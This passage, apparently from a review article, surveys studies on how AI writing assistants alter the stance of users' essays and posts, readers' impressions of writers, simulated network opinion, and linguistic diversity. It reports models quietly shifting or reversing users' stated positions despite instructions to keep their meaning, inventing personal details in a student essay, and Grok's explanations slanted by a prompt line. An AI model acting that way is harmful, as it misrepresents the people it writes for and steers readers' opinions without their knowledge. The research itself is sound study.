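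The students changed their arguments as well. One student's first draft described a car crash that had injured a roommate's friends, weighed up self-driving cars and ended warily. The student's second draft firmly opposed the cars and added a point about lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported the technology's "continued development and careful integration", though it kept the student's refusal to buy one. Both revisions have a clearer thesis than the first draft, but that draft didn't show which thesis the student would choose, so the model's choice was a guess.

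GPT-5 mini also added unsupported details. The most specific cause the student gave for the crash was a windy and slippery road, followed by a list of things that affect drivers in general. The model wrote that "impaired driving judgment" had helped cause it. When told to expand the essay, it added "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", although the student had not been on the trip and was waiting for the group to arrive.

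The team doesn't report how often a conclusion changed, so these examples show only that it happens. The evidence on wording is much stronger, because students and models started from the same drafts and comments. But that evidence covers only one topic and small models from 2025, and newer models may follow a grammar instruction more strictly.

Professionals might check AI text more carefully than students or paid volunteers would, so the team's third study compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. Each paper had one human review and one AI-generated review, according to an AI detector. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. That gap of 0.3 points is much smaller than the full point reported in the paper's abstract. About 6% of the AI reviews listed unclear writing among a paper's main weaknesses, compared with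 14% of the human reviews, while 7% of the AI reviews and 3% of the human ones questioned whether a method would work at a larger scale. Differences between papers can't explain these results because both sets of reviews cover the same papers, but differences between reviewers might, since people who have a chatbot write their review may also read papers differently.

### What readers conclude about the writer

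In the paragraph-writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues, every writer wrote both with and without AI, which avoids self-selection. Each wrote about three political propositions from a pool of 100, with help from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o. Another 10,017 people then read the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved, and answered 29 questions about the text and its writer. The main comparison includes the writers' edits and excludes AI paragraphs they liked less than their own.

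AI help changed the answers to all 29 questions. The table gives some of the larger changes, in points on a 100-point scale or as a multiple of the odds.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative text | +23.4 points |
| Optimistic writer | +9.6 points |
| Clear text | +9.5 points |
| Friendly writer | +4.5 points |
| Angry writer | −3.7 points |
| More educated writer | odds × 5.3 |
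| Writer with a higher income | odds × 4.4 |
| Native English speaker | odds × 4.1 |

If a reader had a 70% chance of taking the writer for a native speaker, multiplying the odds by 4.1 would raise that chance to about 91%. No two of the three models shifted the same impression significantly in opposite directions. The changes were smaller when writers supplied more of the text. Across the 20 questions with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's numerical rating of the proposition, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

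Readers also thought that AI-assisted writers held more extreme opinions, which seems to contradict the neutral essays about money. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Röttger's models received the writer's position and could argue for it more firmly than the writer had, whereas GPT-4o mini sometimes received only an open question and responded with several sides. Neither team tested this explanation, but it fits the chat logs. If it is right, AI help can strengthen or weaken a stance depending on what the writer supplies.

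Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate overall. This is better evidence of distortion than the neutral essays, because it includes a record of what the writers thought. A stronger impression might still be more accurate when someone holds a firm opinion but expresses it badly. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than the one they had written.

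The impressions also affected readers' behavior and opinions. In one follow-up experiment, 802 readers could give part of a 20p payment to a paragraph's author. They were told that the author would receive triple the amount and might return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted authors. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones.

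The gains in trust and persuasion were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions the most, at 2.49p and 2.87 points. Where it had changed them little, trust rose by 0.58p and persuasion did not rise significantly. Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion itself caused the larger gains. But AI changed impressions most when the original was weak, so the high-distortion AI text was also being compared with some of the poorest human paragraphs, and better writing could explain part of the difference.

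### A remedy that made the assistant less popular

On average, writers rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. Röttger and colleagues therefore tried to remove the exaggeration in an experiment where the models turned bullet points from 769 new writers into paragraphs. They first added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be chance.

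A method called reranking worked better. The team trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on the readers' ratings from the main study. One used a writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would see in that writer's own paragraph, and the other predicted the stance they would see in an AI paragraph. The assistant then generated ten candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted strength of opinion came closest to that predicted for the writer's own paragraph. The system weighted exaggeration more heavily (0.688 per point) than understatement (0.448 per point) because more writers objected to exaggeration.

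Suppose the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph is 70, which is 20 points from the neutral midpoint of 50. A candidate at 75 is 5 points too strong and gets a penalty of 3.4. A candidate at 64 is 6 points too weak but gets a penalty of only 2.7, so the system chooses it. The formula compares only distances from the midpoint, so a candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match even though it takes the opposite side. However, a model that works from the writer's reasons is unlikely to produce such a candidate.

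Reranking reduced the exaggeration to 3.4 points, less than half its original size. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Reranking also removed about 27% of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, which writers liked. Readers tend to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so reducing one impression without the others is hard. A company that adopted this method would offer a more faithful assistant, but fewer customers would prefer its paragraphs to their own.

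## The "improve my post" button and the opinion of a whole network

People on a social network read one another's posts, so a tool that edits many of those posts can influence people who never use it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) estimate how far this influence could spread. They first measured how LLMs change the stance of short texts, then put the results into a mathematical model of people who keep adjusting their opinions to what their neighbours post. They measured the changes in stance on real text but have so far only simulated the spread through a network.

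### How nine models edited posts on 13 topics

The human texts came from two collections that earlier researchers had labelled by stance. One contains single sentences from the web on eight topics, such as gun control and the death penalty. The other contains Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Abortion is in both, so together they cover 13 topics.

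The models had to turn each sentence into a post, or improve an existing post, while keeping "the user's voice and meaning". They ranged from small models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma 3 12B, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model edited each text 15 times, five times for each of three differently worded requests. One request for the Twitter posts was to make them "more engaging", which invites a stronger statement than a request for polish does.

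To score stance, the team used five embedding models. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts in favour to get one reference point, and did the same for the texts against. A new text's score depends on which point it lies closer to. If its similarities to the two points are s₁ (in favour) and s₂ (against), the formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/T))

T is a constant, tuned on 40 labelled texts per topic, that controls how quickly a small difference in similarity becomes a confident score. For example, invented similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 with a T of 0.05 would give a score of 0.73. The final score is an average of all five results, with more weight on the more accurate embedding models, and runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). It fell on the same side as the human labels for about 90% of the web sentences and 87% of the Twitter posts. Agreement was lowest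 on feminism, at 82%.

The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. The team averaged it over up to 200 posts from each side, using a statistical model that does not treat the 15 edits of a post as independent observations. They left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view.

Gemma 3 12B moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B behaved similarly, while Qwen3 8B showed a clear bias only on feminism. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) describe an overall push towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

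The table shows the share of each model's edits that switched a post to the opposite side, counting only posts from the side that the model tended to weaken.

| Model | Feminism, against → for | Climate change, against → for | Gun control, against → for | Death penalty, for → against | Atheism, for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 57% | 32% | 22% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 47% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
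| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 22% | 18% | 17% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 19% | 37% | 13% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 15% | 21% | 11% | 2% |

Some of these reversals are beyond doubt. One user mocked a report of Arctic ice cracking in summer with "SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally and produced an earnest warning that ended in #ClimateAction. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one with #ProChoice. Misread sarcasm can't be the whole explanation, because misreading alone should affect both sides, and Gemma 3 12B reversed 61% of the posts against feminism but only 0.4% of the posts for it.

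### What the stance score can and can't detect

The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is in favour, not how strongly the text supports something. One user wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world "makes me ugly", and added #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as a proud declaration for equality, and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965. The new post is much easier to recognise as feminist. The score can't show whether human readers would now see its writer as more of a feminist, and the team acknowledges that it didn't ask any.

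Some of the atheism scores have little to do with atheism. In one post, a user worried about becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. The post scored 0.231, and a wordier version from Gemma 3 27B scored 0.061. Neither version argues against atheism, so the classifier was probably responding to religious vocabulary.

Tone may cause a similar problem. Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favour of both Trump and Clinton, which doesn't look like a political preference. Models tend to write cheerfully, as readers noticed in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and cheerful prose about a person or cause may lie closer to the supportive examples even if its stance is unchanged.

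The team checked the method by telling Gemma 3 12B that it held political views, in steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As the instructions became more liberal, the model's edits moved towards Clinton and away from Trump, so the score responds to real changes in stance. But a classifier that rated all AI prose slightly too high would also pass this test, because the error would be about the same at every step. The comparison between instructions is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the bias under the neutral instruction.

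Many opponents here moved towards support, but Röttger's readers found AI-assisted writers more extreme. The difference may come from the material, since a short sarcastic tweet often only implies its position, and the model can get it wrong.

### A model's stated opinion is an unreliable guide to its edits

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether a model's stated opinion on a topic predicts the bias in its edits. They had each model complete a sentence beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the answer. Across pairs of model and topic, stated opinion and editing bias had a moderate positive correlation. The researchers infer that a model's opinion influences its editing even when the model is instructed to preserve the meaning.

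By contrast, the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism when asked, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable to it. This may be because posts in favour of atheism often ridicule religion, and the models remove the argument along with the ridicule. The published examples suggest this explanation, but the team didn't test it. Gemma 3 12B changed "Jesus is not dead , he wasn't real" into a respectful post about how the story of Jesus continues to inspire people, and the score fell from 0.757 to 0.108. A company that tests only its model's answers to political questions would miss this effect.

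The models' similarity matters for a network because rival tools may all push their users in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models are similar because they learned from much the same internet text. Röttger and colleagues instead point to the later stage of training, when developers reward answers that human raters like. Raters may like text that seems informed, confident and upbeat. The movement towards both Trump and Clinton fits this second explanation better.

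### From one edit to everyone's opinion

The network model extends one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an innate opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, they combine it with the opinions they perceive among their neighbours:

next opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × neighbours' average perceived opinion

The weight λ (lambda) is a person's stubbornness. Without AI, people perceive their neighbours' opinions correctly. With AI, an opinion x appears to others as:

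f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that survives editing. The tool leaves one opinion, ν (nu), unchanged and pulls all others towards it. Tsirtsis and colleagues call ν the neutral point, but it need not be politically neutral. For example, a tool with a ν of 0.9 pulls almost everyone towards support. The effect is like adding an "invisible neighbor" whom everybody listens to and who never changes position.

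The average opinion is easy to work out if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, meaning that the weights other people give to each person add up to the same total. Nobody's opinion then counts for more than anyone else's in the average, and the shape of the network drops out of the calculation. Let X₀ be the average innate opinion and X the average once it has stopped changing. Then:

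X = λX₀ + (1 − λ)[mX + (1 − m)ν]

Moving the terms with X to one side and subtracting X₀ gives:

X − X₀ = (1 − m)(ν − X₀) × (1 − λ) / [1 − m(1 − λ)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the one-step shift, or how far a single round of editing moves the average post. The network multiplies that shift by the fraction that follows. The fraction exceeds 1 if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so amplification requires people to give more weight to their neighbours than to their own starting point.

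The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let λ be 0.2, m 0.9, ν 0.7 and the average innate opinion 0.5. The first round of editing makes the average post look like 0.52. Readers give what they see 80% of the weight, so their average opinion rises to 0.516. The tool edits their next posts too, and the average opinion rises to 0.528, then 0.536, in ever smaller steps until it levels off at about 0.557. The fraction is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86, and multiplying it by the one-step shift of 0.02 gives the total shift of 0.057.

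The final shift depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ were 0.5, the final shift would be 0.018, slightly less than the one-step shift, and at 0.8 it would be only 0.005. The shift is also reversible in this model. If the platform withdrew the tool, the average would move back toward 0.5, covering a fifth of the remaining distance each round.

### The gap between two camps

The same tool also affects how far apart people end up. Suppose that half the population starts at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, and that each camp gives 95% of its attention to its own side and 5% to the other. The difference between what the two camps hear is then 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, times the difference between what they post. ν cancels out because it pulls on both camps equally. If G₀ is the innate gap and G the final one:

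G = λG₀ + (1 − λ) × 0.9 × mG, so G = λG₀ / [1 − 0.9m(1 − λ)]

Without AI, m is 1 and ordinary conversation narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.286. With the tool, the gap narrows to 0.227. The lower camp ends at about 0.444 instead of 0.357, and the upper camp at 0.671 instead of 0.643. The tool moves both camps towards its preferred opinion, but it moves the lower camp about three times as far because that camp is further away. Opinions both shift in one direction and become more alike, so a study would need to report the average and the spread together.

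The tool also narrows the gap each time it edits a post, so the two camps' posts differ by only 0.205. Someone who judged opinion from the feed would overestimate how much the two sides had converged.

### Simulations with partial adoption

Real influence is seldom balanced, and not everyone uses a writing tool, so Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the process on samples of real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter sample has 81,306 users and nearly 1.8 million follower links. They used curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits instead of the straight line mx + (1 − m)ν. A random share of users passed every post through the tool, and the rest never did. The opinions were artificial, scattered around 0.25 for one camp and 0.75 for the other.

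In the main simulation of opinions on abortion, 40% of users began as supporters and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side for all 100 rounds. It moved further towards support as more users adopted the tool. Across topics, edits with a larger bias produced a larger shift in the same direction. The shift on abortion was greatest when users were least stubborn and when the two camps were almost equal in size, with the tool's edits biased towards the smaller one.

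With 60% of users on the tool, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-step bias. This is a ratio, so it can be large even when the shift is small. In the balanced version of the model, the ratio always stays below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their own starting opinion, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about a tenth at most. The ratio also rises as editing becomes lighter, even though the total shift shrinks towards zero. The simulated networks are not balanced, so the limit doesn't apply to them exactly.

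In one extension of the model, users become less stubborn when their neighbours disagree with them, and less likely to use AI when they hold strong opinions. The average opinion moved further towards the tool's side when strong opinions discouraged AI use more, and less far when disagreement reduced stubbornness more. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from the basic model, and the team does not explain them.

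### Assumptions that could change the answer

Nobody has measured λ for political opinions on a social network. Experiments and field data support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but the studies that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite include small groups and book clubs, whose members listen to one another more closely than people scrolling through a feed do. Views on abortion may be much more stubborn than a λ of 0.3 implies, and then the network would dampen the bias.

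The model also deliberately leaves out any direct effect of an edited post on its own writer, although the autocomplete experiments suggest that people can adopt the views they put their name to. This makes the estimate too low. But the model also assumes that readers take every edited post at face value and never unfollow anyone. The effect would be smaller if readers recognised AI prose and skipped it.

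The gap narrows only if m is less than 1. In *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, Michaud and Jansson (2026) allow editing to exaggerate opinions as well as moderate them. Near the middle of their scale, editing multiplies an opinion by (1 − ρ) + ρα, where ρ is the weight of the reformulated version and α is its strength. If ρ is 0.5 and α is 1.2, the result is 1.1. With m at 1.1, the two-camp formula gives a gap of 0.385, compared with 0.286 without AI. Röttger's finding that readers judged AI-assisted writers to be more extreme is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

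Michaud and Jansson also distinguish a tool that edits a post for its sender from one that adapts it to each reader. If two groups receive the same mixture of posts, editing for senders can't give them different messages. In their model, tailoring posts to readers can by itself drive the groups apart, because each reader gets a version closer to what they already believe. A personalised summary might work this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues apply the same transformation for every reader, so their model can't represent tailoring.

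The assumption that 60% of users adopt the tool looks high. Wachter and colleagues note that LinkedIn offered its writing tool, the closest real example, to premium users. In the invented example above, the shift is 0.057 if everyone uses the tool, 0.039 if 60% do and 0.004 if 5% do, assuming users are spread evenly through the network.

LinkedIn announced the end of the tool, called "enhance your post", on 30 July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The announcement dealt with low-quality and inauthentic posts, not political bias. Hari Srinivasan, the company's chief product officer, said that the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice", according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*. The models in the study were also told to preserve voice and meaning, so the promise needs testing.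 Proofreading is a narrower task, however, and the student essays on self-driving cars moved much less when a model corrected only their grammar than when it had an expert's comments to act on.

### An instruction in X's "Explain this post" button

A platform can also change how readers understand a post without changing its words. On X, readers can press the "Explain this post" button to get background on someone else's post from Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions for Grok to rebuild the feature and test it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life.

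They sent each post to Grok 4.1 Fast five times through xAI's API, with web search switched on. Every answer contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral. A factual statement could count as taking a side. One of the examples given to GPT-5.4 as a guide was a finding about when a fetus can feel pain, labelled "for".

When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers to the same post, the team estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% credible interval of 9 to 38 points. It was 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one.

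This imbalance could have come from the posts themselves, if the pro-life ones happened to raise points that were easier to back up. The team's next test avoided that problem by keeping the posts the same and removing the four guidelines X gave Grok one at a time. One was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects.) Including that guideline raised the difference in support by 20 points and the difference in opposition by 5. Without it, neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, and no other guideline significantly increased both.

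Wachter and colleagues attribute the bias to the words about challenging mainstream narratives, but the experiment removed the whole sentence, so the word "based" or the combination may be responsible instead. The experiment does show that a platform can change the balance of its explanations by editing a line of text, without retraining the model. It doesn't show that anyone at X intended to favour one side of the abortion debate.

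The posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, and the rebuilt feature may differ from the one users see. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a separate study, led by Convovo with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, that found additional invisible instructions in some requests to Grok. An auditor who relies on published instructions may therefore be testing an incomplete version. The audit also measured only Grok's claims, and did not test whether they changed readers' views of abortion or of the person who wrote the post.

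### Whether EU law covers a bias of this kind

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's two main laws on the subject, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, would probably not prevent such biases. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, but doesn't make clear whether they must test for or disclose a tendency to shift opinions when editing. Providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but the team doubts that a slanted edit would qualify, since the Act gives examples such as illegal, false or discriminatory content spread at scale.

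Other parts of the AI Act come closer but have limits. Systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election count as high-risk, but a button for improving posts has no such stated purpose. The Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Someone who clicks "improve", reads the result and posts it might well fall under that exemption. Even if the post were labelled, readers would learn that AI had been involved but not how it had shifted the opinion expressed.

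The Digital Services Act looks more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. That wording could cover a tool that shifts the opinions of a whole network. But according to Tsirtsis and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that biased edits cause such effects, and a court might not accept biased but accurate text as a systemic risk.

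The team's conclusion that existing rules are "powerless" is stronger than this analysis supports, and so is the title of the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*. The team itself attributes part of the gap to a lack of evidence, which a simulation can't supply. The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to platform data to study systemic risks. They could use it to compare users who had an editing tool with similar users who did not, and check whether their followers' opinions changed. But the team expects enforcement to be difficult because large technology companies are resisting the EU's rules and have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support independent research access.

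## Is writing becoming more alike? Texts before and after ChatGPT

If popular tools edit millions of texts in similar ways, collections of published writing should have changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for that change in three studies, using seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). The studies examine style, so they can't show whether writers now agree more.

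### Better stories, less variety

Experiments had already given a reason to expect a change. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered whether a story suited its audience and might find a publisher. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

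The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. Scores for unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

A story can be rated more novel and still be more typical, because each rater read only six stories. Someone who reads one story about a haunted lighthouse may find it original, but an editor who receives forty of them won't. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a whole get less variety.

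Padmakumar and He (2024) found a similar narrowing in argumentative essays. According to a summary of their experiment in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), essays by different authors became less diverse when people wrote them with an instruction-tuned model, one trained further to follow requests. That training may be part of the cause. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer, instruction-tuned models use a narrower range of grammar, and especially of vocabulary, than older models without that training.

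*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI-assisted work was more alike by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of the time a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more like the rest of its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece is like its own, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

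*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few of the studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and a few others found less variety in essays and artworks made after AI tools spread. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both findings as tentative.

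### Three archives, month by month

Sourati and colleagues' first study covers about 778,000 texts: short stories from a Reddit forum, articles from the American local news site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. All three series start in January 2018. The Patch series ends in November 2023, and the other two end a year later.

The team scored every text on five measures of complexity: how often words repeat, how unpredictable the word choice is, what share of the words are distinct, how many words occur only once, and how far apart grammatically linked words are. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across texts and averaged the five variances. The average would be zero if every text were equally complex on each measure, whether the texts were all simple or all difficult.

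They then fitted a model to each series:

variance = starting level + a × time + b × (1 after ChatGPT's launch, 0 before) + c × time since launch

Here a is the trend before the launch, b is any sudden jump at the launch, and c is the change in trend afterwards. The estimate of c was negative for all three sources. On arXiv the variance was already falling, and after the launch it fell almost three times as fast. On Reddit the variance showed no reliable trend before the launch and declined after it. On Patch the variance had been rising slightly, dropped suddenly at the launch, and then declined, though this decline only just reached statistical significance.

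Sourati and colleagues describe both an immediate shock and a lasting effect, but the shock appears only in the Patch data. It is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because local reporters would have needed time to adopt it. Something else may have changed at Patch around then.

The team next used an AI detector called Binoculars to estimate how much of each month's text AI had written. They then ran a Granger causality test to check whether past AI use helped predict the variance beyond what the variance's own past values predicted. It did on arXiv and Reddit, but not on Patch.

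Despite its name, this test concerns order in time, not cause. The Reddit version also has little data for the number of values it estimates. It uses the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimates 41 numbers from 62 months of data, and most of the months in the series precede ChatGPT. The Patch version has even less data, so its failure to find a link is only weak evidence that none exists.

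Dates alone can't separate the effect of AI from other changes after 2022. Variance would also fall if a forum lost its most eccentric writers, or if a research field attracted many newcomers who imitated the same papers. Average complexity scores also rose over the period, and because some of the measures have a ceiling (the share of distinct words can't exceed 100%), that rise could by itself reduce the variance a little. Still, in the archives of three quite different kinds of writing, variance began to fall or fell faster after ChatGPT's launch, as one would expect if AI were a cause.

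### The spread of "emphasize"

Vocabulary is a more specific sign of AI influence. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini finish them, and compared the model's words with the journalists'. Across 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

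For each language, Juzek took the 20 content words that the model overused most and counted them in real news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and by an average of 15.1% across all 34. Words that the model and the journalists had used at the same rate became 4.5% less common. The model also overused words with similar meanings in different languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

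The changes ranged from +88.9% in Romanian to −33.2% in Persian, with +25.5% in English. The archive's mix of news sites shifts from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this, so the figures for individual languages are less reliable than the average. The list of words also depends on the model. Claude Haiku's preferences correlated strongly with GPT's (0.85), but Gemini's correlated much less (0.46).

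News in many languages has moved towards the same few ideas, but Juzek cautions that this doesn't mean the languages are becoming more similar overall.

Kosch and colleagues found no narrowing of language in the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years, and the move towards longer words and denser prose began before LLMs were available. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021 but fell back to their historical level in 2026. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* likewise finds that the grammar and vocabulary of *New York Times* articles changed little over the years it compares.

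The CHI result conflicts with Sourati's less than it seems to. If AI help gives every paper a rich vocabulary, the average paper uses more varied words, but papers differ less in how varied their words are. Whether a study finds a gain or a loss then depends on which of these it measures. The data on shared phrases are harder to reconcile, because they compare papers directly and showed no sign of convergence by 2026.

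### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues' second test avoids the problem of changing authors. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite 1,000 of the Reddit stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or make it clearer. Any difference in variance between the originals and the rewrites must therefore come from the models.

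The team reports that rewriting cut the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation fell by 11% to 29%. That is a much smaller drop than in the squeezed row of the rent control table, where the standard deviation halved.

The headline range also leaves out three of the twelve combinations of model, source and instruction for which the team gives full figures. Gemini reduced the variance of the abstracts by only 18% when it corrected their grammar, and that of the stories by 16% when it rephrased them, a difference that could be chance. The only combination that made styles more varied was Llama 3 correcting the grammar of the abstracts, which increased their variance by 23%. All three models tested are now more than two years old.

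Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the meaning. In their embedding comparison, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, and four team members who compared 20 pairs of Reddit fiction by hand rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average. These results are weak evidence that rewriting preserves arguments, because an embedding can easily miss a reversal like the one Claude Haiku made in an essay on self-driving cars, and we can infer little about political posts from 20 pieces of fiction.

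### Guessing who wrote a text

Style carries information about the writer, and Sourati and colleagues measured how much of it LLM rewriting removes. They collected texts, including student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress, whose writers' traits they knew from questionnaires or public records. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied the same programs to LLM rewrites.

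The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a program's guesses are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of the program's advantage over random guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
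| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The team describes an average drop of 6 points, which is large for programs that were never very good at this task. Rewriting removed between a third and most of their ability to do it.

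After rewriting, the programs also more often misclassified authors as older, male, Democratic and low in empathy. The party result is weaker than it looks, because the speeches date from the 1870s to the 2010s. Putting a nineteenth-century speech into modern prose could change the predicted party even if the model has no political bias.

These programs learned only from original texts, unlike the one that Chen and Chen retrained, so some of the information may have survived in a form they couldn't detect. Sourati's third study tests whether known links between words and traits still hold in the rewrites. In the original texts, women in Congress used more negative emotion words than men by 0.25 standard deviations, but in the rewrites the gap shrank to 0.09. The link between neurotic personalities and negative emotion words remained intact. The team also counts the link between extraversion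 and pronouns as lost, but that correlation was already tiny and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan look at something more personal than age or party. Their Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER), the drop in a program's ability to recognise authors after rewriting, has this formula:

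IER = acc(f(x), a) − acc(f(g(x)), a)

Here x stands for messages new to a program f, a for their true authors, and g for the AI assistant that rewrites them. The function acc gives the share of authors that f identifies correctly. Malik and Awan used two such programs. One counts short sequences of letters and words, while the other, LUAR, is a neural network built to recognise authors. Shuffling the words in each message cut LUAR's accuracy from 71% to about 21%, so its predictions depend on more than which words appear.

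The table shows what happened when a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote messages to sound clear and professional.

| Messages | Program | Correct before | Correct after | IER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | Letters and words | 81.0% | 42.5% | 38.5 |
| Blogs, 50 authors | LUAR | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Work email, 20 authors | Letters and words | 93.8% | 65.1% | 28.7 |
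| Work email, 20 authors | LUAR | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News, 25 authors | Letters and words | 91.0% | 81.0% | 10.0 |
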